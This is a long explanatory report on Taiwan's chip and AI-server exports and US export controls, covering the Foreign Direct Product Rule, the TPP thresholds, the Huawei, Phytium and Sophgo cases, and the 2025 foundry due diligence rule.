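# Taiwan's chip export choices and the US-China contest over AI computing power

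## How AI chips and servers are made, and what passes through Taiwan

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Taiwanese firms, at home and abroad, build most of the servers that hold them. Taiwan's government and companies therefore affect how much AI computing power China has when they decide what to make for Chinese customers and what to ship to them. The United States wants to limit China's AI computing power, and many of its rules apply in Taiwanese factories and ports.

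The restrictions date from 2020, when US rules cut the Chinese technology company Huawei off from Taiwan's largest chipmaker. Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal* reports that in early December 2026 Taiwan's economics ministry was reviewing wider controls on advanced chips and watching for AI servers reaching China illegally through other places. Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, was also re-examining some of its shipments in Taiwan.

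Developers train an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, which takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, so a developer with more chips can train a larger model, or the same model sooner. Developers also need chips to run the finished model for users. Better chips reduce the number needed. Nvidia projects that training a model of ten trillion parameters in one month takes a quarter as many processors with its newest system, Vera Rubin, as with the previous one. A country that can get only older chips has to buy and power many more of them for the same work.

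Armed forces and weapons laboratories can use the same hardware to simulate weapons, search satellite images and intercepted signals, steer autonomous vehicles and look for weaknesses in an opponent's software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, introduced its main controls on advanced computing chips in October 2022, citing national security, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

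### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and pays other companies to manufacture them. About 31,000 of its 42,000 employees worked in research and development at the end of its 2026 fiscal year. The *Business* section of its February 2026 annual filing lists its main suppliers. Nvidia buys wafers from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung, and memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Contractors including Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final products. Hon Hai and Wistron are Taiwanese.

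Taiwan's part begins when Nvidia sends a finished layout to TSMC. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. It builds the circuits on silicon wafers, each of which holds many copies of the processor, and the single copies are called dies. The research group Epoch AI puts this step about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. Nvidia's H100, the chip that many of the export rules of recent years had in view, and its successors in the Blackwell family both come from TSMC's 4-nanometre processes. ("4-nanometre" is the name of a manufacturing generation; a smaller number means a newer one.)

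TSMC's share of this step depends on which market is measured. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC had about 90% of the world's advanced-node production in 2025. Across all generations of chips, Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) puts TSMC at 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 6% and China's largest foundry, SMIC, at 5%. For the second quarter, TrendForce counted 72.5%, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), close to Counterpoint's 73%. IDC's forecast for 2026, reported by Zeng (2026), is only 44% because it covers a wider market that includes companies manufacturing their own designs. The 90% figure is the most relevant to AI chips, but it measures TSMC's share rather than Taiwan's, so it includes whatever TSMC makes at its newer plants in Arizona.

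Dependence on TSMC has since deepened. AI chips are moving from 4-nanometre to 3-nanometre production, where Samsung and Intel are behind. Chip designers also fix most designs one to three years ahead, so they cannot switch foundries at short notice. In April 2026, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* described the result as a temporary "single-supplier dynamic dominated by TSMC".

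While TSMC makes the processor, other companies make its memory. An AI chip spends much of its time fetching numbers, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, and a Rubin processor, the current generation, has 288. Korean companies make most HBM. SK Hynix had 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). No Taiwanese company appears in that ranking, though Taiwan's Nanya has 2% of the market for ordinary memory.

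The memory then goes back into Taiwan's part of the chain, where advanced packaging joins it to the processor. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a layer of very fine wiring. Epoch AI estimates that this happens roughly eight weeks before shipment. Packaging has been one of the industry's tightest bottlenecks for several years. In 2025, four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply but only about 12% of the advanced dies. The world therefore had plenty of dies but too little capacity to turn them into AI chips. Epoch AI infers these shares from company revenues and analysts' reports because TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, but the gap between 90% and 12% is far too wide to be explained by errors in those estimates.

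TSMC has expanded quickly in response. Epoch AI relies on estimates that its capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 packaged wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and Zeng reported a target of 125,000 in March 2026. Nvidia has reserved more than half of the capacity for 2026 and 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*. Customers who cannot get capacity at TSMC go to SPIL, which is also Taiwanese, to Amkor of the United States, or to Intel, which has a rival technique. There is no reliable figure for Taiwan's share of packaging as a whole. Epoch AI treats TSMC's capacity as the world's supply of CoWoS, which is roughly accurate for 2025 but somewhat overstates TSMC's share now.

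A packaged chip is mounted on a board, and the board goes into a server, a computer built around several AI chips. Buyers increasingly receive whole racks. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack contains 72 Rubin processors and 36 conventional ones, and the company names "Taiwan's top server makers" among those manufacturing and shipping it. According to the trade publication AEI's review of the first quarter of 2026, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build in bulk for cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, while Asus and Gigabyte sell under their own brands to businesses and governments. Other Taiwanese makers include Compal, Inventec and Pegatron. How servers are sold has some bearing on smuggling, because Microsoft runs the servers it orders, whereas a branded server may pass through a distributor to a buyer the manufacturer has never met.

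Foxconn alone had roughly 40% of the world market for AI servers in early 2026, TVBS News reported with the company's first-quarter results. The usual figure for all Taiwanese firms together is "over 90%", which comes from Taiwan's economics ministry in March 2024 and counts shipments by Taiwanese manufacturers (Chuang and Ke, *Taiwan delivers over 90% of global AI server shipments, says MOEA*). These manufacturers have plants in China, the United States, Southeast Asia and Mexico as well as in Taiwan (Taipei Times, 2026), so a server from a Foxconn plant in Mexico counts towards the 90% without passing through Taiwanese customs. Business Sweden's *Taiwan’s Leadership in the Global AI Supply Chain Stays Firm*, a trade-promotion briefing, makes this a different claim, that Taiwan itself is "producing over 90% of global AI servers".

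Contract makers selling directly to data-centre operators took 50.2% of worldwide server revenue in the first quarter of 2026, down from 64.1% a year earlier, according to Seminara and Fernandez (2026) at IDC. The drop probably reflects a change in who sells the servers more than in who builds them, because the revenue went to branded vendors, and the ministry expected all the American brands to buy their AI servers from Taiwanese partners.

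Lin Bo-chi of the Market Intelligence & Consulting Institute, a Taiwanese research body, told reporters in September 2026 that server makers would continue expanding abroad because customers want production in the United States. Lin expected Taiwan to keep the more valuable work, including developing new models and making the boards that carry the AI processors (Focus Taiwan, 2026). If Lin is right, servers assembled in Texas will often contain boards made in Taiwan.

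The last step is installation in a data centre. Nvidia estimates that a site with 100 megawatts of power can hold 40,000 Rubin processors, and a national project in Japan is to have 27,500. Nvidia often does not sell directly to the data centre's operator. Its direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors, who resell the chips, so Nvidia may know little about the data centres where they end up.

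### How the rules measure a chip

US rules restrict some chips more than others, and their main measure of a chip's strength is total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. A chip typically does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so without this correction a maker could make the same chip look stronger or weaker by choosing which figure to quote.

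The legal definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), counts a multiplication and its accompanying addition as two operations. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the definition takes the highest result. It also uses the rate for "dense" calculation, which excludes the speed a chip gains by skipping zeros.

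That last point matters for anybody reading a brochure. Nvidia advertises the H100, in its most powerful version, with 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A footnote on Nvidia's data sheet for the chip explains that this figure assumes skipped zeros ("sparsity") and that the rate is half as high without them. The dense rate is therefore 1,979 trillion, and

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

At 16 bits the chip is half as fast but the numbers are twice as long, so speed multiplied by bit length stays the same. The threshold for the most tightly controlled class of chips is 4,800 on this measure. Nvidia gives Rubin's dense 8-bit rate as 17,500 trillion operations a second.

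| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations a second, in trillions | TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip exactly at the threshold | 600 | 4,800 | 1 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 | 140,000 | 29 |

Rubin's 4-bit training rate of 35,000 trillion operations per second also gives 140,000. Its 16-bit rate would give only 64,000, which does not matter because the rule uses the highest result. The advertised 4-bit rate of 50,000 trillion does not count because it is a sparse figure.

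The threshold has not changed as chips have improved, and a Rubin processor now exceeds it by a factor of 29. It is a limited guide to how useful a permitted chip would be, because many chips below 4,800 can together do what one chip above it does, with some extra power and wiring. BIS tried to address this with a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. It is aimed at small, efficient dies that a builder could use in bulk. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 still falls into the strictest class if its density is 5.92 or more, which at that TPP means a die of about 270 square millimetres or smaller.

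TPP also does not measure memory. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, because of its memory and interconnect speeds. The control list covers HBM separately, based on a stack's bandwidth per square millimetre.

A foundry receives a layout to manufacture and relies on the designer to tell it how the finished product will perform. For this reason, BIS has since January 2025 required foundries to presume that an advanced processor belongs in the strictest class unless a statement from an approved designer or a transistor count shows otherwise.

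### Why US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

US export law covers a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a customer in Shenzhen, even if the chip never enters the United States, through the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) gives two ways in which a foreign-made item can come under US regulations. The item may be the direct product of certain US technology or software, such as a design program. Or it may come from a plant that is itself a product of such technology. This second test is broad because a plant meets it if just one "major component" is a product of that technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

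This covers practically everything made in an advanced chip factory. Every leading foundry uses machines from American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and a wafer that passes through even one of these machines falls under the rule. The rule also applies to machines made outside the United States, since its text covers equipment "whether made in the U.S. or a foreign country", as long as it is the product of the listed US technology.

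Whether a shipment that comes under US regulations needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the customer. The FDPR has several versions that combine these factors differently, and two of them matter most in Taiwan's case.

One belongs to the US Entity List, the list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled goods only under licence. An ordinary entry affects goods that US law already covers, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can add a footnote that extends the licence requirement to goods made abroad with US technology. BIS introduced footnote 1, which applies to Huawei, in August 2020 (BIS, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List*, 2022). This footnote has no performance threshold. In its comparison of the different versions of the rule, BIS describes the product covered as "any item". A foundry therefore needs a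 licence to make even a slow, cheap chip or an unfinished wafer for a company with this footnote if the listed US technology went into making it. The footnote applies whether the listed company is the buyer, a middleman or the final user. Footnote 4 works in much the same way, with a slightly longer list of US technologies.

The other version, for advanced computing, covers only powerful chips and the computers that contain them, but it applies even if the customer is not on any list. A licence is needed to send these goods to China or to a group of other countries, which included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam when Nvidia described it. A licence is also needed to send them anywhere in the world to a company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China. Another clause covers technology that a Chinese company has developed for producing a chip,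 the kind of technology a designer gives to a foundry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), published that December, later added to the FDPR.

American officials cannot enter a factory in Hsinchu as they could one in Texas, so the rule works mainly through commercial pressure. TSMC needs American machines, spare parts and design software, and it would also struggle without its largest AI customers, which are American and include Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

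The weak point is that both versions of the rule require "knowledge" that the goods are going to a restricted customer or destination. A foundry or server maker that honestly believes a false account of the buyer may therefore ship them without a licence, and the rule then has to be enforced against somebody further along the supply chain, often in another country.

### Three different choices

"Chip exports to China" can mean any of three things, and an argument about one of them often borrows its evidence from another.

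Taiwanese foundries may make chips that Chinese companies have designed. Nvidia has no part in these transactions, and China gains a processor of its own. Under the FDPR, a foundry needs a US licence to make anything for a footnote 1 company, or to make a chip above the thresholds for any other Chinese company. Within those limits, the foundry decides which orders to accept, and making phone or car chips for Chinese customers that are not on any list is ordinary business. Taipei can forbid more under its own export control law, which it began to use against Chinese chip companies in 2025. Refusing Chinese AI chip orders would probably cost TSMC little at present, because it has more orders for advanced packaging than it can fill.

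A company may also ship finished chips or servers, mostly of American design, to China. The US government has the most control over these shipments, since Nvidia or the server maker needs a US licence for anything above the thresholds. Taiwan's government can also require an export permit, and China's can block the imports. In February 2026 the US government licensed small quantities of the H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, for particular customers in China. Nvidia said in its filing that it did not know whether China would let them in. The licence required an inspection in the United States before delivery, so a chip sold under it would go from Taiwan to the United States first.

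Taiwanese manufacturers also ship servers to third countries, for example to a data-centre company in Southeast Asia, with papers that are in order. The buyer may use the server itself, rent its computing power over the internet to a customer in China (remote access), or send the machine on to China (diversion). Washington decides which countries exporters need a licence to ship to, and a rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers five more of them. Taipei decides what its customs service checks, and the manufacturer decides how closely to examine a new customer. None of them decides what happens to the server after it arrives, and Taiwan's export records will list it as a sale to the country where it first landed.

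## 2020 to early 2025: US rules limit which Chinese customers Taiwan's foundries may serve

### Huawei loses its main chipmaker

Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer in 2020, when new US rules ended the business between them. Huawei makes phones and network equipment, and its subsidiary HiSilicon designs many of the chips in them but has no factory. The US government had put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but TSMC could keep supplying it because US regulations did not yet cover most chips made in Taiwan from HiSilicon designs.

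BIS brought those chips under US regulations on 15 May 2020 by widening the Foreign Direct Product Rule. According to Greenberg Traurig's *US Commerce Department Issues New Export Restrictions Targeting Huawei*, the wider rule covered a chip if its design came from Huawei's software or technology and the foundry used essential production equipment that was either American or made with certain US technology. A foundry that knew such a chip was going to Huawei now needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Expands Export Restrictions on Huawei* (2020) predicted a significant effect on foundries outside the United States that worked for HiSilicon. Foundries had until 14 September to deliver chips already in production, according to Covington's *Commerce Department Amends Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule* (2020).

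The May rule still let Huawei buy chips designed by other companies. BIS ended that in August by dropping the condition that Huawei had designed the item. Since then, footnote 1 has covered any item made with the listed US technology.

By then TSMC had already stopped taking new orders from Huawei, a step it took in May and disclosed in July, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). Shipments stopped on 15 September. Caixin's *TSMC Won’t Sell Chips to Huawei in Fourth Quarter* (2020) reported that in October TSMC's president, C. C. Wei, declined to comment on reports that the US government had allowed the company to sell Huawei limited quantities.

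Huawei accounted for about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019. Losing a customer of that size within four months would badly damage most suppliers, but demand for 5G equipment was strong and TSMC had other buyers for its factory capacity. When TSMC announced the cut-off, it also reported quarterly revenue of $10.38 billion, up 28.9% on the year before, and an 81% rise in profit. Those results don't show the effect of losing Huawei, because the quarter still included chips made for it.

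Huawei had no comparable alternative to TSMC. TSMC had made Huawei's phone processors. It also made Huawei's AI processor, the Ascend 910, on its 7-nanometre N7+ process until 2020, according to TechPowerUp's *Huawei Obtained Two Million Ascend 910B Dies from TSMC via Shell Companies* (2025). Chinese foundries could not yet make 7-nanometre chips in bulk. Footnote 1 also kept Huawei from buying even simple chips from TSMC or any other foundry with American machines, unless BIS granted a licence.

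### Phytium and the military supercomputer

The next cut-off affected Alchip Technologies, a much smaller company in Taipei that designs chips for other companies. In 2020, Alchip earned 39% of its revenue from one Chinese customer, Tianjin Phytium Information Technology, which designs processors for servers and supercomputers. TSMC manufactured those processors.

On 8 April 2021 BIS added Phytium and six other Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), BIS said they had helped to build supercomputers "used by China's military actors" or in weapons programmes. Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary, said supercomputing was vital to developing nuclear and hypersonic weapons.

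A Washington Post investigation published that week described one such machine at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, which a major general of the People's Liberation Army runs. The machine calculated the heat and drag on hypersonic missiles. According to passages that the University of Colorado Boulder (2021) reproduced, Phytium presented itself as a commercial company and did not publicise its links to military research. The evidence came largely from public documents and anonymous former officials and analysts.

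Alchip stopped all Phytium-related production within a week. Its shares lost more than a third of their value, Prothom Alo's *Taiwan chip firms to adhere to new US rules* reported. TSMC suspended new orders from Phytium, leaving the company to supply its customers from a stockpile of 7-nanometre chips, according to South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*.

US law may not have required the two companies to go so far. The listing imposed a licence requirement on items subject to US regulations but, unlike footnote 1 for Huawei, did not by itself extend those regulations to more foreign-made goods. Alchip did not know whether its Phytium products were covered and was collecting documents so that its American lawyers could decide. It said it would obtain a US permit if necessary. It halted production before it had the answer, presumably because it considered the risk of a violation worse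 than losing 39% of its revenue.

The Business Standard's *Taiwan says its chip firms will adhere to new US rules* quotes Wang Mei-hua, Taiwan's economics minister at the time, as saying that companies had to follow Taiwan's own rules and would also "pay attention and accord with the key criteria of the US rules". Zafar's *Taiwan Minister States TSMC Did Not Ship Military End-Use Products To China* reports that Wang also denied that any Taiwanese product had been intended for military use. Alchip and TSMC may well not have intended any military use, but the designer that bought their processors chose which supercomputers to put them in.

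### The 2022 and 2023 thresholds

Until October 2022, the United States restricted particular Chinese companies. It then began to restrict a kind of chip for every customer in China. Under the first version of the rule, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at a speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia could therefore comply by lowering either figure. For the H800, its replacement for the H100 in China, it kept the calculating speed and cut the connection speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, described the H800 to the House science committee as a degraded H100 that Nvidia had developed to meet these rules. Slower connections hinder training because the chips in a large cluster constantly exchange intermediate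 results, but skilled engineers can organise the work so that less data has to move. The Chinese company DeepSeek largely trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia chips, most of them H800s and H20s, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*.

BIS concluded that chips like the H800 were nearly as good for training as those it had restricted, and in October 2023 it removed the connection speed from the test. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own to put a chip in the strictest class, and BIS added the performance-density test, with its limit of 5.92, for smaller chips. The rule also created a second class just below, for data-centre chips that meet either of these conditions:

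- a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92;
- a TPP of at least 1,600, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, falls just outside all of these limits. It performs 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, so

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368,

which is 32 short of the 2,400 in the first condition. Its die has the same area as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, so

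performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9,

and this is below the 3.2 in the second. Nvidia evidently designed the chip to fit the rule.

| Chip | TPP | Connection speed, gigabytes a second | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Free to sell | Licence needed |
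| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Would have been free to sell | Free to sell |

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, which makes it a poor chip for training large models. But Nvidia restored the fast connection and gave the chip 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, more than the H100's 80. Memory is especially important when a finished model is answering users, so the H20 was much more useful for this work than one would expect from its TPP. In July 2025 it still significantly outperformed any chip Chinese companies were mass-producing, especially in memory, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025). The US government had begun requiring a licence for it in April 2025.

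The same thresholds limited what Chinese designers could order from Taiwan's foundries, and the October 2023 changes closed several loopholes. One change, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, was a worldwide licence requirement for sales to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. BIS also added 13 Chinese organisations developing advanced chips to the Entity List with a footnote 4 designation.

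Foundries still depended on designers to tell them whether a chip exceeded the threshold. To help, BIS issued "red flags", warning signs that oblige an exporter to investigate further. One was a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors (the switches that make up a chip's circuits). A foundry that saw both had to treat the chip as probably controlled, whatever its customer claimed.

### TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

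In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's best AI processors, and found that TSMC had made the chip inside. TechInsights had not published the finding, but Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported it on 22 October, citing people who knew of the teardown. TSMC believed it had not supplied Huawei for four years.

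According to a Taiwanese official who spoke to the news agency AFP, TSMC discovered on 11 October that chips it had made for a "specific customer" had ended up with Huawei. It halted shipments to that customer and notified the US and Taiwanese authorities. Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) reported this account and TSMC's statement that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

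The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with links to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time, and it had ordered a chip that matched the one in the Ascend 910B. Clarke reports in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that Sophgo denied ever having a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. The US authorities did not accept this, and in January 2025 BIS added 16 organisations to the Entity List, including Sophgo. Fourteen were in China and two in Singapore.

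According to a letter to BIS from the House Select Committee on China (2026), TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers that Sophgo ordered as if for its own products and then diverted to Huawei, which obtained the dies in 2023 and 2024.

Three published estimates of how many dies Huawei received agree fairly well, though they rest on different kinds of evidence. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* gives the lowest. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. This figure is a minimum, and although the officials may have had access to TSMC's own records, outsiders can't check their count.

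Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips to the design that Sophgo ordered. He concluded that these had "likely ended up with Huawei", according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2025). His estimate counts all the chips produced, so it would overstate the number Huawei received if Sophgo kept some or TSMC still held some when it stopped shipping.

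The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis puts the number of dies at more than 2.9 million in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, based on its own industry data. The $500 million in the committee's letter also comes from SemiAnalysis. Together, the two figures imply that TSMC earned around $170 per die.

This stock was large compared with Huawei's total sales of AI processors. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and puts the 2025 total at 805,000, including 653,000 of the newer 910C. A 910B contains one of these dies and a 910C contains two, so Huawei needed 0.5 to 0.76 million dies for 2024 and about 1.46 million for 2025, or 2.0 to 2.2 million in all. Two million dies from TSMC would have come close to covering both years' output. If the higher estimates are right, the stock could have covered all of it, with several hundred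 thousand dies to spare for damage in packaging.

SMIC made some of Huawei's dies, so Huawei probably drew on its TSMC stock more slowly than this. Huawei was still using TSMC dies a year after the supply ended. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had examined several Ascend 910Cs in 2025 and concluded that TSMC made their dies, while older high-bandwidth memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix. Ascend sales in these years are therefore weak evidence of what Chinese factories could make, and Huawei's later output is better evidence.

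### The halt in November 2024 and the unpaid penalty

The US government first responded by asking TSMC in November 2024 to stop supplying a range of advanced chips to Chinese customers, according to 3DTested's *Taiwan bans chip exports to Huawei, SMIC*. BIS can impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company, which is much quicker than publishing a rule. Despite the halt, some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the United States tightened its rules on 19 November 2026, a person with direct knowledge told Reuters (The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, 2026).

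The Commerce Department also investigated TSMC. In October 2024 the company said there was no evidence that it was under investigation, according to heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. By April 2025 Reuters was reporting an investigation that could end in a fine of $1 billion or more. US regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion fine would require transactions worth at least $500 million.

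TSMC does not appear to have paid anything. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China still called the fine a "potential" penalty, although some accounts, including 3DTested's, treat it as already imposed.

The maximum is also a poor guide to what TSMC might eventually pay. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for selling $72 million of controlled goods and software to Huawei between 2020 and 2024 (Morales 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*). That is half the value of the sales, or a quarter of the maximum under the same formula. At Bosch's rate TSMC would owe about $250 million. The cases differ, however. TSMC reported the problem itself and had sold to an intermediary, but its chips were far more important than anything Bosch sold to the computing power that the controls are meant to limit.

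### How the January 2025 foundry rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a more lasting response, the foundry due diligence rule, on 16 January 2025, and foundries had to comply from 31 January. In explaining the rule, BIS acknowledged several weaknesses in the earlier system. A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the total processing performance (TPP) threshold without triggering the red flag. A customer could order a modest die from the foundry and have another company package it into a much more powerful product. Contracts sometimes prevented a foundry from examining a customer's design file, and even a foundry that could open the file might be unable to work out the chip's performance.

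The new rule therefore starts from the manufacturing process, which the foundry always knows and which is harder to misrepresent. If a foundry makes a logic chip (one that calculates rather than stores data) at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of those processes, it must presume that the chip belongs in the strictest class and is meant for a data centre. The presumption applies when the foundry or a packaging company wants to send the chip anywhere in the world. It does not apply to finished computers, which have their own entries on the control list.

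This covers a huge number of harmless chips, including the processors in most modern phones. A foundry can overcome the presumption in one of three ways.

The simplest way is to have an "approved" designer. BIS named 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek, and a foundry may accept their statements about a chip's TPP and performance density. If an approved designer states that a chip is above the threshold, the ordinary licence rules still apply. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China cannot join the list, because BIS thinks they could come under heavy pressure to give a foundry false information.

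Other designers can count as "authorised" without individual approval if they are headquartered in Taiwan or in one of a group of countries that cooperate with the United States on export controls, and if neither they nor their parent company is located in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An authorised designer gives the foundry details of its business. Every quarter, the foundry passes these to BIS with the name and quantity of each controlled or presumed-controlled chip it has sold to that designer. BIS meant this arrangement to be temporary, until companies could apply for approval. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) later moved the application deadline from 13 April to 31 December 2026. A designer that applies after the deadline keeps authorised status for only 180 days.

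A foundry with an unlisted customer can instead package the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and count the transistors. If the finished package has fewer than 30 billion, the presumption no longer applies. For comparison, the H100 has 80 billion. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, because BIS expects transistor counts in ordinary chips to keep growing.

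The third way uses the same transistor limits, but an approved company packages the chip and vouches for its transistor count. BIS approved 24 such companies, including ASE and Powertech of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States, and TSMC itself. This closes the gap that existed when a separate company did the packaging, because the company that vouches for the chip has seen the complete package.

The count is a deliberately cautious estimate. The foundry multiplies each die's area by the greatest number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up all the dies in the package. If a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion and passes, but a package with two of them counts as 50 billion and fails. A real die usually has fewer transistors than this maximum, so a designer close to the limit can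 ask the foundry for a better estimate based on the design file.

If the foundry cannot overcome the presumption in any of these three ways, it must treat the chip as a controlled AI chip and obtain a licence wherever one is required. The rule would have stopped Sophgo's orders even if nobody had discovered Huawei's involvement. The presumption would have applied because the dies came from an advanced process. Sophgo was Chinese, so it could not have qualified as approved or authorised. TSMC sent the dies out unpackaged, so neither TSMC nor an approved packager could have vouched for the transistor count.

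Under the rule, a Chinese designer could still order a 7-nanometre chip if TSMC or an approved packager confirmed that it was small enough. The United States restricted this route, among others, in November 2026.

The foundry rule also had a legal problem. It defines which chips a foundry must presume to be controlled, but the worldwide licence requirement for those chips came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued the same week. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two rules as working together, with the AI Diffusion Rule aimed at chips rerouted through third countries and the foundry rule at Chinese orders placed with foundries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

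In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that this had removed the requirement that made the foundry rule effective (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). A foundry might now believe it could send advanced dies without a licence to an unvetted company in, for example, Singapore or Malaysia. The 2023 rules still required a licence for direct sales to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, so the risk came from intermediaries that concealed such a connection. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee, raised the same concern three weeks later, but he added that, as far as the committee knew, foundries including TSMC had followed the rule throughout. If so, compliance for over a year depended partly on TSMC's caution about a requirement whose legal force was uncertain, much as Alchip's compliance had in 2021.

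### What a foundry can know about its customer

Controls that name a customer worked quickly in Taiwan because companies knew whom to refuse. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in the month the rule appeared, and Alchip took less than a week to drop a customer that brought in more than a third of its revenue. The same controls failed for months or years with Sophgo because the company placing the order was not on any list.

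From late 2023, US rules required a licence for any Chinese customer's chip above the TPP threshold. Sophgo was known to be Chinese, so knowing that its chip exceeded the threshold would have been enough to reveal a problem, even if TSMC had not discovered Huawei's involvement. According to Taiwan News, Heim pointed out that the chips were designed for AI applications. TSMC had also manufactured the first Ascend 910, although Huawei may have changed the layout too much for the resemblance to be obvious. These facts suggest that TSMC could have asked harder questions about the chip's performance, but they do not show that it knew the chip exceeded the threshold.

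TSMC also had little to gain from ignoring any problem with the order. The $500 million, spread over two years, was less than 5% of what TSMC earned in a single quarter of 2020. But a foundry may give less scrutiny to an order that is small by its standards, and this one was enough to supply most or all of Huawei's AI processors for two years.

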